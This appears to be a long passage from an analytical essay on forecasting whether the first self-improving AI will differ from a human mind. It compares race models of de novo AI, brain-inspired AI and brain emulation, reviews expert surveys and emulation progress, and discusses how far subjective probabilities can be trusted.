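Today's language models clearly differ from human minds in origin, because their builders did not copy a brain. If the first self-improving program descends from them, P(D|S) should be at least 0.95 when D means a difference in origin. The main doubt is whether someone would count neural networks as copies because their designers borrowed a few ideas about nerve cells.

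Today's systems also differ from human minds in most of the details of architecture and algorithms that engineers can specify. Claude's workspace is the best evidence of resemblance, but it is one shared principle in a system that learns, remembers and does addition very differently from a person. A probability of about 0.85 that such a system does not think like a human seems reasonable. The estimate would be lower for someone who cares only about the broad organization of reasoning, and higher for someone who cares about how each step works.

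The evidence on internal representations is more evenly balanced. Different models increasingly represent the same things as similar, and they seem to share some of this structure with brains, but nobody has established that they share all of it. An estimate near 0.5 is reasonable mostly because there is no agreed standard for how much overlap is enough.

Today's systems resemble people most in their behaviour, at least in conversation, so P(D|S) judged by behaviour might be about 0.3. Someone who also counts their uneven abilities and lack of lasting memory might put it at about 0.7. Motives are harder to judge, and the evidence doesn't justify moving far from 0.5. A model can represent panic or concern and act accordingly, but without the bodily causes those states have in people, and its training can give it aims that no person has.

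These estimates are judgements, and they can't simply be multiplied, because a program that differs from a human mind in one sense is more likely to differ in another. If the program must differ in every sense, the probability should be no higher than the lowest estimate. If any one difference is enough, it should be at least as high as the estimate for origin. The 2011 question was about design, so for a program descended from today's language models, the answer should be close to the estimates for origin and architecture.

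## Comparing the routes to human-level machine intelligence

Evidence from language models is a good guide to D only if the first self-improving program descends from them. A forecaster who wants to allow for other designs can ask which of the three routes that Eth described will reach human-level machine intelligence first: de novo AI, brain-inspired AI or whole brain emulation. That route will probably also produce the first program that can do serious research on its successor, so P(D|S) is roughly the chance that the first route to succeed produces something unlike a human mind.

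### The race model

For each route, the forecaster needs a curve for when it would arrive if nobody were working on the other two. Let f(t) be the probability per year that the route arrives at time t, and F(t) the probability that it has arrived by then. De novo AI wins at time t if it arrives then and the others have not arrived yet. Adding up these chances over all times gives

P(de novo first) = ∫ f_N(t) × [1 − F_B(t)] × [1 − F_E(t)] dt

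where N, B and E stand for de novo AI, brain-inspired AI and emulation.

The integral becomes very simple if each route has a constant *hazard rate*, which means the same chance of arriving in every year that it has not yet arrived. The chance that a route comes first is then its own rate divided by the sum of the rates:

P(de novo first) = r_N / (r_N + r_B + r_E)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rates are 4, 1.5 and 0.5 per cent a year. They add up to 6 per cent.

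| Route | Yearly rate | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | 4% | 67% |
| Brain-inspired AI | 1.5% | 25% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.5% | 8% |

In this example, P(D|S) is 92 per cent if every brain-inspired design counts as unlike a human mind and 67 per cent if none does. How the forecaster classifies these designs affects the estimate more than the chance that emulation reaches human-level intelligence first.

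Each route's chance of arriving first depends only on the ratios between the rates. Halving all three rates leaves the last column unchanged but doubles the average wait for the first arrival, from about 17 years to 33. Someone can therefore have a firm opinion about D with almost no opinion about when S will happen.

A constant rate describes emulation badly, because nobody could finish an emulation next year. Suppose instead that its rate is zero for 25 years and 0.5 per cent a year after that. There is a 25 per cent chance that neither of the other two routes succeeds in those 25 years, so emulation's chance of coming first drops from 8 to 2 per cent. Even if emulation were certain to arrive as soon as the 25 years ended, its chance of coming first would be only 25 per cent.

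A program that is good at little besides coding might start to improve itself before it reaches human-level intelligence, while a partial brain emulation would probably be useless as a researcher. This gives de novo AI an extra advantage in reaching S, so P(D|S) should be a little higher than the race model suggests.

### When one route helps another

The formula should not multiply the chances for the three routes, because the routes are not independent. To emulate a brain, neuroscientists have to find out how its neurons compute and learn, and AI developers could use those discoveries long before anyone scans a whole human brain. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (in a passage reproduced on the web page *brain emulation*) that progress towards emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead.

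Suppose funders spend more on emulation, and its rate in the example above doubles to 1 per cent a year. If the routes were independent, its chance of coming first would rise from 8 to 15 per cent. But if the resulting discoveries also double the rate for brain-inspired AI, to 3 per cent, emulation's chance rises only to 12.5 per cent. Brain-inspired AI, which the funders were not trying to help, gains more, with its chance rising from 25 to 37.5 per cent.

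When brain-inspired AI and emulation share an uncertainty, putting their average rates into the formula underestimates de novo AI's chance of coming first. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that neuroscientists will or won't work out how the brain computes. If they do, the rates for brain-inspired AI and emulation are 3 and 1 per cent, and if they don't, both are zero. The average rates are still 1.5 and 0.5 per cent, which would give de novo AI a 67 per cent chance. But de novo AI comes first half the time in the first case and always in the second, so its overall chance is 75 per cent.

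### The Uncertain Future

*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented a web application that let people build a forecast of this kind from their own beliefs. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI, thought that futurists relied too much on single, vivid stories about how AI would arrive. The institute's *Uncertain Future*, named after the application, dates most of the programming to the summer of 2008 and the release to December 2009.

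Users drew a probability distribution for each of several quantities, such as how long computer chips would keep improving and how much computation it would take to model a brain. They also estimated the risk of nuclear war or another disaster that would set science back. Each question had a list of experts' views beside it, so that someone who knew nothing about nuclear war could use an expert's estimate. The experts were not always reliable. One of them, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, thought in 2008 that he might model a complete human brain on a single machine within ten years if computers kept improving.

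The application used the answers about hardware and neuroscience to calculate the chance that "neuromorphic" AI would exist by each future year. Users drew a separate curve for "non-neuromorphic" AI. According to the explanatory page *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*, the application combined the two curves by treating the routes as independent. If a user gave one route a 30 per cent chance by 2050 and the other 50 per cent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 per cent. If the routes were not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent.

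Sources define "neuromorphic" differently. In the application, it meant copying the brain in as much detail as possible and running the copy as software, which is close to emulation. AI built by reverse-engineering the brain only at a broad level counted as non-neuromorphic, so a user who expected non-neuromorphic AI to come first might still have expected it to think much like a person. Eth uses "neuromorphic" for AI based on this broad-level reverse-engineering. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI* defines the term as AI that copies most of its functionality from the human brain but is not an emulation.

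Rayhawk and colleagues noticed that the future a user thought most likely often had a probability of less than half. Two people who disagreed about AI could also use the application to find out which of their estimates caused the disagreement, though not which estimate was right.

### A model of emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when emulation would arrive. A Monte Carlo model generates many random scenarios and counts how they turn out. Each of Sandberg's scenarios went as follows:

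1. Pick the level of detail that an emulation needs, centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, and work out how much computing power that takes.
2. Pick a budget for computing between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Generate a possible future for the price of computing power from historical data, and find the year when the budget buys enough.
4. Pick a year within the next 30 for serious research on scanning to begin, and add about ten years for it to succeed.
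5. Pick how long neuroscientists need to turn a scan into a working model, with a much wider spread.

Emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. If hardware is ready in 2058, scanning in 2041 and neuroscience in 2049, for example, emulation arrives in 2058.

Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios. He then repeated the exercise with different assumptions about computing power:

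| Assumption about computing power | Scenarios that never have enough | Median arrival in the others | Middle half of arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, growth levels off | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 |
| Alternative data, growth levels off | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 |
| Growth never levels off | None | 2115 | 2101–2129 |

The last row gives the latest dates, even though its assumption looks the most optimistic. A curve that never levels off has to fit the whole historical record, so the faster growth after 2000 has little effect on it.

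The dates cover only the scenarios in which emulation eventually arrives. In the main version, it arrives in 80 per cent of scenarios, and in half of those it arrives by 2064, so the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40 per cent. The overall probability is lower, because Sandberg assumed that a computer can reproduce what a brain does and that neuroscientists will eventually learn to interpret the scans. He didn't think anyone could estimate how likely those assumptions are to be true.

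How detailed an emulation must be is a particularly important unknown. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that emulation is infeasible because it would have to model individual molecules. Sandberg's model partly supports him. In that model, there is unlikely ever to be enough computing power if an emulation needs much finer detail than the level of the brain's proteins.

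Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 per cent of the main scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. The order affects S as well as the date. If hardware comes last, $1 million of computing will run at most one emulation, which could do about as much research as the person it copies. If neuroscience comes last, computers may already be cheap enough to run thousands of emulated researchers, who could arrive with little warning.

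Sandberg modelled only emulation, but his dates can go into the race formula. Suppose that from 2014 de novo AI and brain-inspired AI have the rates used above, 4 and 1.5 per cent a year. The chance that neither has arrived is then 12 per cent in 2053, 6 per cent in 2064 and 3 per cent in 2080. If those three years are equally likely arrival dates for emulation, and we allow for the 20 per cent of scenarios without it, its chance of coming first is between 5 and 6 per cent.

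Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses. Its main value is to show which guesses matter. The assumption about computing power, for instance, can move the median by half a century.

### What people expected

Sandberg and Bostrom had asked about the routes directly in January 2011, at a conference of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, report how 32 people answered when asked how similar the first human-level machine would be to the human brain:

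| Most likely option | People |
|---|---|
| Extremely close to biology (whole brain emulation) | 8 |
| Substantially inspired by biology | 12 |
| Completely artificial | 12 |

With so few answers, this result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Answers also did not differ significantly between philosophers, computer scientists and other participants. Sandberg and Bostrom called the poll informal and advised treating it with great caution, because the participants had chosen to attend and some had come in groups that probably shared the same views.

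Each participant circled only the option they thought most likely, so emulation's 8 votes out of 32 also don't mean that the participants gave it a 25 per cent chance. If all 32 had given de novo AI a 40 per cent chance, brain-inspired AI 35 and emulation 25, all 32 would have circled "completely artificial".

The form's explanation of "completely artificial" was that human brains and artificial brains would be related "as birds are to planes". But the design of planes is partly based on birds, so a participant might have circled "completely artificial" for a machine that borrowed important principles from the brain.

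In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a larger survey from 2012 and 2013, which 170 of 549 people answered. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute the most to a machine that can do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of approaches, and 29 per cent chose whole brain emulation.

The overall average of 29 per cent combines groups with very different views. Among people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, 46 per cent chose emulation. Among the 100 most cited AI researchers, 29 replied and none chose it. If one in ten of the most cited researchers had favoured emulation, a random sample of 29 would contain no supporters only about 5 per cent of the time. The conference group supplied about two-thirds of all the votes for emulation, so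 the average mostly reflects how many people from those conferences replied.

Cognitive science was the most popular choice, at 48 per cent, followed by computational neuroscience and integrated cognitive architectures, at 42 per cent each. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which were later combined to produce language models, each got between 35 and 40 per cent. These figures suggest that even specialists had little idea which approach would soon do best. However, people could choose several approaches, so the figures don't show which one they thought most likely to succeed.

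In 2008, Hanson expected emulation to arrive before hand-coded AI. He later bet Matthew Barnett, who writes about forecasting AI, that "ems", Hanson's word for emulated people, would come before de novo AGI. Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on the forecasting site Metaculus. In about September 2024, the combined forecast of 71 people put Hanson's chance of winning at 3 per cent.

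This forecast is better evidence than the polls, because the forecasters gave probabilities and had seen what language models could do. But the question has no separate category for brain-inspired AI, so the other 97 per cent is not the probability of D.

### The case for brain-like AI

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that the middle route deserves more attention. He divides the brain into two parts. The larger one, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns during a person's life. The smaller one, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies inborn drives, such as hunger and the desire for company, that guide what the larger part learns.

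Byrnes thinks researchers could discover how the larger part of the brain learns without having to understand the drives or scan anyone's brain. They could then attach whatever drives they liked to this general learning method. The resulting machine would learn and reason much as people do, so it would fail D in architecture. It might still satisfy D in motives, because nobody would have copied the inborn drives that make people care about one another.

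He also doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence. People learn from far less text, so the brain probably does something worth copying. But language models might become able to improve themselves without learning as efficiently as a person. If there is a 30 per cent chance that they stall before then, and a two-in-three chance that brain-inspired AI would then get there first, brain-inspired AI has about a 20 per cent chance from this argument alone.

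### Where emulation stands

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. Both produce the same outputs as a brain, but an emulation does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would resemble the writer in design as well as behaviour, so it would either remember the event or report that it could not.

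Building an emulation takes recordings of a brain's activity, a map of its structure and a computer model that combines them. All three have improved greatly since 2008. For example, researchers can now record from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, up from a few thousand. But no method can yet record every electrical spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal, even a worm.

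Maps of structure have advanced faster. The first complete wiring diagram, or *connectome*, was of a worm with about 300 neurons. A biologist quoted in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* remembers that researchers in the 1970s gave up on their computer and traced the worm's neurons on photographs with coloured markers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's map cost $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

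*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presents a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system that Google made with the Janelia research campus and other partners. According to International Business Times, the map covers more than 300 million connections, in an animal with roughly 150,000 neurons. The human brain has more than half a million times as many neurons.

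The next large step is a mouse brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the 2025 report's writers, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping one would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly to pay people to check the computer's tracing. The essay argues that better methods could now do it in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. These methods include swelling the tissue so that ordinary microscopes can see its details, labelling neurons with different colours, and using AI to check the tracing. At that price per neuron, a human brain would still cost over $100 billion, but the essay's author expects the first human emulation within the next few decades.

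Mapping a brain is not enough to emulate it, however. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for decades, and their models reproduce only some of its behaviour. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but little about how strongly each one affects the others, how the connections change as the animal learns, or what the chemicals that spread through the brain do. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody knows which of these details an emulation needs.

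Simulations can be much larger because they leave such details out or fill them in with typical values. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a 2025 model of a mouse's cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The researchers built it from databases of cell types and connections rather than a complete map of one mouse's cortex. The model is therefore good evidence that computers can run large brain models, but it does little to show that anyone can emulate a particular brain.

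The same doubt applies to a more ambitious project. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reports that Stanford scientists plan to collect data for five years and train a model of the human brain on it, though questions remain about whether this is feasible or useful. If the model learns only to reproduce the recordings, it could be a simulation rather than an emulation, however accurate its predictions.

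Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world are directly trying to achieve brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if the count includes related work. More money could speed up their work, but so could better AI, which already does most of the neuron tracing. Emulation is therefore most likely to arrive early if AI is advancing quickly, in which case de novo AI is likely to arrive even earlier.

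### How the odds have moved

In 2011, a quarter of the people in the Oxford poll thought brain emulation was the most likely route to human-level machine intelligence. By late 2026, researchers had mapped the brains of flies, while AI companies were using language models to do much of the research on the next generation of models. Emulation has progressed since 2011, but the main alternative, language models, has progressed far more.

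A forecaster in 2026 might therefore give de novo AI a rate of 10 per cent a year, brain-inspired AI 1 per cent, and emulation zero for 15 years and 1 per cent after that. At these rates, which are again invented, emulation has about a 2 per cent chance of coming first, close to the Metaculus forecast. De novo AI has an 89 per cent chance and brain-inspired AI 9 per cent. Faster progress in AI would lower emulation's chances further. Clark's 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 corresponds to a rate of about 35 per cent a year, which leaves less than a 1 per cent chance that no route will have reached human-level intelligence within 15 years.

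To turn these shares into P(D|S), the forecaster also needs the chance that each kind of winner would be unlike a human mind. For architecture and algorithms, this might be 0.85 for de novo AI, the estimate for descendants of today's language models, 0.5 for brain-inspired AI and zero for emulation. Then

P(D|S) = 0.89 × 0.85 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.80

Treating the 2011 votes as probabilities, with the same three values, gives a P(D|S) of only 0.51. Most of the increase to 0.80 comes from emulation and brain-inspired AI now seeming less likely to win. Someone who finds Byrnes persuasive might raise brain-inspired AI to 20 per cent and lower de novo AI to 78, but P(D|S) would fall only to 0.76. The chance that language models count as unlike a human mind matters more. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.6 would reduce P(D|S) from 0.80 to 0.58, even with de novo AI just as likely to win.

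## How far to trust such probabilities

A P(D|S) of 0.80 can only be a *degree of belief*, which measures how strongly someone expects an event, given what they know. Nobody has built a strongly self-improving program, so 0.80 can't be the share of such programs that turned out unlike a human mind.

Forecasters can find their own degree of belief by comparing bets. Suppose a forecaster can choose between two bets that each pay $100 in 2040. The first pays if people have built a self-improving program that does not think like a human by then. The second pays if the forecaster draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. If they prefer the second bet when 60 balls are red and the first when only 20 are, some number in between makes the bets equally attractive. If that number is 45, their probability is 0.45. This works for events that have never happened, because the forecaster only has to say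 which bet they prefer.

The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes thought that some uncertain events can't be given a probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains that Knight described events that people can list but can't assign probabilities to. In 1937 Keynes gave the price of copper in twenty years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention as examples, and wrote, "We simply do not know." On this view, a forecaster who has to choose between the prizes will still arrive at a number, but it will have no basis.

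The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, replies that a probability doesn't have to show how much someone knows. He compares a fair coin, a coin that may be biased towards either side, and an unknown process whose results someone has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The chance of heads is 50 per cent in all three cases, though we know much more about the fair coin.

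The knowledge behind a probability affects how far new evidence should change it. After three heads in a row, the chance of another is still 50 per cent for a coin known to be fair. For a coin that could have any bias, Laplace's rule gives 80 per cent. So a forecaster who puts P(S) at 0.5 should also explain what would change that estimate.

In another essay, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander recommends 50 per cent for any statement about which someone knows nothing. This can't work as a general rule, because it gives inconsistent answers. Someone who applies it directly to "S and D" gets 50 per cent, but someone who applies it to S and then to D given S gets 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. Keynes seems right that total ignorance doesn't lead to any particular number. But nobody who has followed AI research is totally ignorant about S, so the question is whether they know enough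 for their number to be useful.

### No cases, no theory, no record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster could justify such an estimate with past cases, a theory or a record of accurate forecasts, but they think all three are missing.

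Insurers can use past cases because next year's car accidents will resemble last year's. Their estimates might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers they count. Narayanan and Kapoor think nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough to give even a rough number. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and physics helps them work out how often larger ones should happen, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress.

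Someone who has forecast one kind of event well, such as elections, has not shown that they can forecast another, such as extinction. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while half of the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent or less.

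Even a long record can't show who is better at judging very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show which is better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

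This problem hardly affects S and D, because few serious estimates of either are close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, since forecasters can build up a record on them. But they warn that a milestone may mean less than its name suggests. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought policymakers could learn very little from it. D is even harder to settle, because two people could examine the same self-improving program and still disagree about whether it thinks like a human.

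### Replies to the sceptics

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. He agreed with their advice to choose policies that help across a range of estimates, but thought the range should include high ones.

Often no such policy exists, and people have to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had no large trials to draw on, so they had to use their judgement. Because doing nothing is also a choice, people in such cases cannot avoid relying on rough and disputed probabilities.

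Forecasts of unusual events can also be informative. Forecasters on Metaculus raised the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is one success, and wars have many more precedents than self-improving programs, but it shows that a crowd of forecasters can respond sensibly to evidence without an agreed reference class.

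Alexander replied that people who refuse to estimate can slip from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine", which he called the "safe uncertainty fallacy". He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody could foresee the long-term effects of AI and that society should press ahead. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what it would do, but that would be no reason to relax. Likewise, even if nobody can know whether people will build a self-improving program, it doesn't follow that they won't.

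Cowen also called extinction by AI a "distant possibility". Alexander asked whether that meant 33, 5 or 1 per cent, and suspected that the phrase let Cowen dismiss the risk without defending a number. Someone who plans as if an event will not happen is treating its probability as low, whether or not they say so.

The physicist Leo Szilard recalled a similar conversation from 1939. Enrico Fermi had called a nuclear chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Once Fermi gave a number, Rabi could see that they disagreed about what to do, though not necessarily about physics.

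### Giving a range

A forecaster who finds 0.45 too exact can give a range instead, such as 0.2 to 0.7. This is an *imprecise probability*. The forecaster regards every value in the range as reasonable and doesn't favour any of them.

A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on preparations that will save $100 million if S and D both happen. The expected gain is $10 million if the probability is 0.2 and $60 million if it is 0.7, so the government should pay in either case. If the preparations cost $30 million, the expected result runs from a loss of $10 million to a gain of $40 million, so the range is no longer enough to decide. A single probability of 0.45 would be enough, because it gives an expected gain of $15 million.

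The government then needs another rule. A cautious one is to judge each option by its worst expected result within the range. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga used a pair of bets to show what rules like this can cost:

| Bet | If the event happens | If it does not | Expected result at 0.2 | Expected result at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | +$10 | −$2.50 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | −$5 | +$7.50 |

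Each bet loses money on average at some probabilities in the range, so a cautious person who considers them one at a time will refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a $5 win. Someone with a single probability would always take at least one, because A is worth taking below 0.6 and B above 0.4. A defender of ranges can answer that people should consider the two bets together, but real decisions rarely come in pairs like this.

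Very wide ranges also make it hard to learn from evidence. Evidence that multiplies the odds of an event by ten moves a range of 0.2 to 0.7 up to about 0.71 to 0.96, but leaves a range of 0 to 1 unchanged. For S and D, a moderately wide range seems the most honest way to report what people know, though someone who has to act on it may still need to choose a number inside it.

### When the argument is faulty

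Both ranges and single numbers come from arguments, and an argument can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event X only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|sound) × P(sound) + P(X|unsound) × P(unsound)

Some people have put the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million or less. Suppose one of them has a very good argument, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. If the argument is flawed, let the chance of human-level AI be 10 per cent. Then

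P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the argument's own answer one in a billion would hardly change the total.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a model of medical journals, which suggests that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would need retracting if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are not bad enough to retract. In experiments with trivia questions, people who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million were wrong about 5 per cent of the time. With a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, the answer above rises to about one in 200.

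Physicists have made such mistakes even when the stakes were high. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay helps to heat it. Kelvin's error is the more worrying kind for a forecaster, because checking his arithmetic or measurements would not have revealed it.

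The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven had a subtler flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space. But if such collisions did destroy planets, only people on the surviving planets would be there to consider the evidence. The same selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument for AI. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the problem and corrected the estimate. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), another physicist has since spoken of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, which are negligible next to the chance that the estimate is mistaken.

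The formula also lowers estimates that are too close to certainty. Counting trillion-bit designs gave a P(D|S) of about 1 − 10⁻³⁰. If that argument has a one-in-ten chance of being unsound, and in that case the program would be humanlike with probability 0.3, P(D|S) falls to 0.97.

A small chance of error makes little difference to a moderate probability, but the chance of error in an AI forecast can easily be large. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that Davidson's method is unsuitable for AI, and that if it is, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 per cent. Combining this with Davidson's 8 per cent gives 24 per cent. That result depends mostly on the 40 per cent, which needs a separate argument.

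Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one-in-ten chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a hundred. The methods for estimating D give less protection, because the race between the routes uses the figure of 0.85 from the study of today's language models. If that figure is wrong, both estimates are wrong.

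### Outcomes nobody has listed

Arguments can also fail because they leave something out. Carpenter and colleagues divide AI disasters into those that have already happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Knight's problem was how to assign probabilities to events on a list, but here the list itself is incomplete, a situation Carpenter and colleagues describe with John Kay and Mervyn King's term "radical uncertainty".

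In their remedy, "dark speculation", one group writes detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance specialists estimates how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. The groups repeat the process so that fewer possibilities remain unimagined. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

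Events that have never happened can account for most of the expected loss from AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI accidents of a familiar kind happen once in ten years and cost $1 billion each, an average of $0.1 billion a year. If a scenario that has never happened has a yearly chance of 1 in 200 and would cost $100 billion, it adds $0.5 billion a year, so an estimate based only on past accidents would miss five-sixths of the expected loss.

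Carpenter and colleagues argue that their method can also reduce excessive fear, because the insurers may find that a frightening story is very unlikely. They want the two groups to remain independent, which seems wise because a detailed story can feel more convincing than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable. But the method can't show how many possibilities no one has imagined, and they accept that it will not remove the deepest uncertainty.

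Unlisted possibilities affect estimates of S and D too. De novo AI includes methods that nobody has thought of, but a forecaster who looks only at known methods will leave them out. In the earlier race with invented rates, de novo AI had 4 of the total 6 per cent a year, which gave it a 67 per cent chance of coming first. If unknown methods add 2 percentage points a year to its rate, that chance rises to 75 per cent. Unknown obstacles could also make S less likely, so the joint probability of S and D could move either way.

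### How past forecasts turned out

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. Enrico Fermi, who gave such a reaction a 10 per cent chance in 1939, led the team that achieved one in 1942. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later.

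These experts knew as much about their subjects as anyone alive, so their mistakes are a good reason to distrust confident claims that an invention is impossible or far away. But these cases are not a fair sample of expert forecasts, because people retell the ones that went most spectacularly wrong. Suppose experts dismiss 100 proposed inventions and are right about 90. If writers retell eight of the ten mistakes and two of the correct dismissals, 80 per cent of the famous cases will be mistakes, although the experts were wrong 10 per cent of the time. Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent may not have been a mistake, since events with that probability should happen one time in ten.

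Forecasts of AI have often erred in the other direction. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often said it was 15 to 25 years away, and current predictions looked much like those that had already failed. This is better evidence than a handful of famous quotations, but it shows only that people were bad at choosing dates. They could still be right that human-level AI will arrive.

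*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether recent surveys repeat the old pattern. The median date that AI researchers gave was 2061 in a survey published in 2018, and 2047 in one from 2023. The 2047 date was 24 years away at the time, which is within Armstrong and Sotala's range. But if researchers always predicted AI a fixed number of years ahead, the date would have moved later between the surveys. Instead it moved 14 years earlier, so at least some of the change was probably a response to progress.

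Newer evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. By mid-2025, the organizers could check 38 of its questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

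| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A single result with the average probabilities would favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

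The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

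The people who did best on these short-term questions did not share a particular view of the risks by 2100, so we can't tell from their success whose long-term estimates to trust. But the results justify some doubt about low forecasts of AI progress in the next few years. In METR's 2025 survey about effective compute, for instance, the experts' estimate of 20 per cent now deserves more weight than the superforecasters' 8 per cent.

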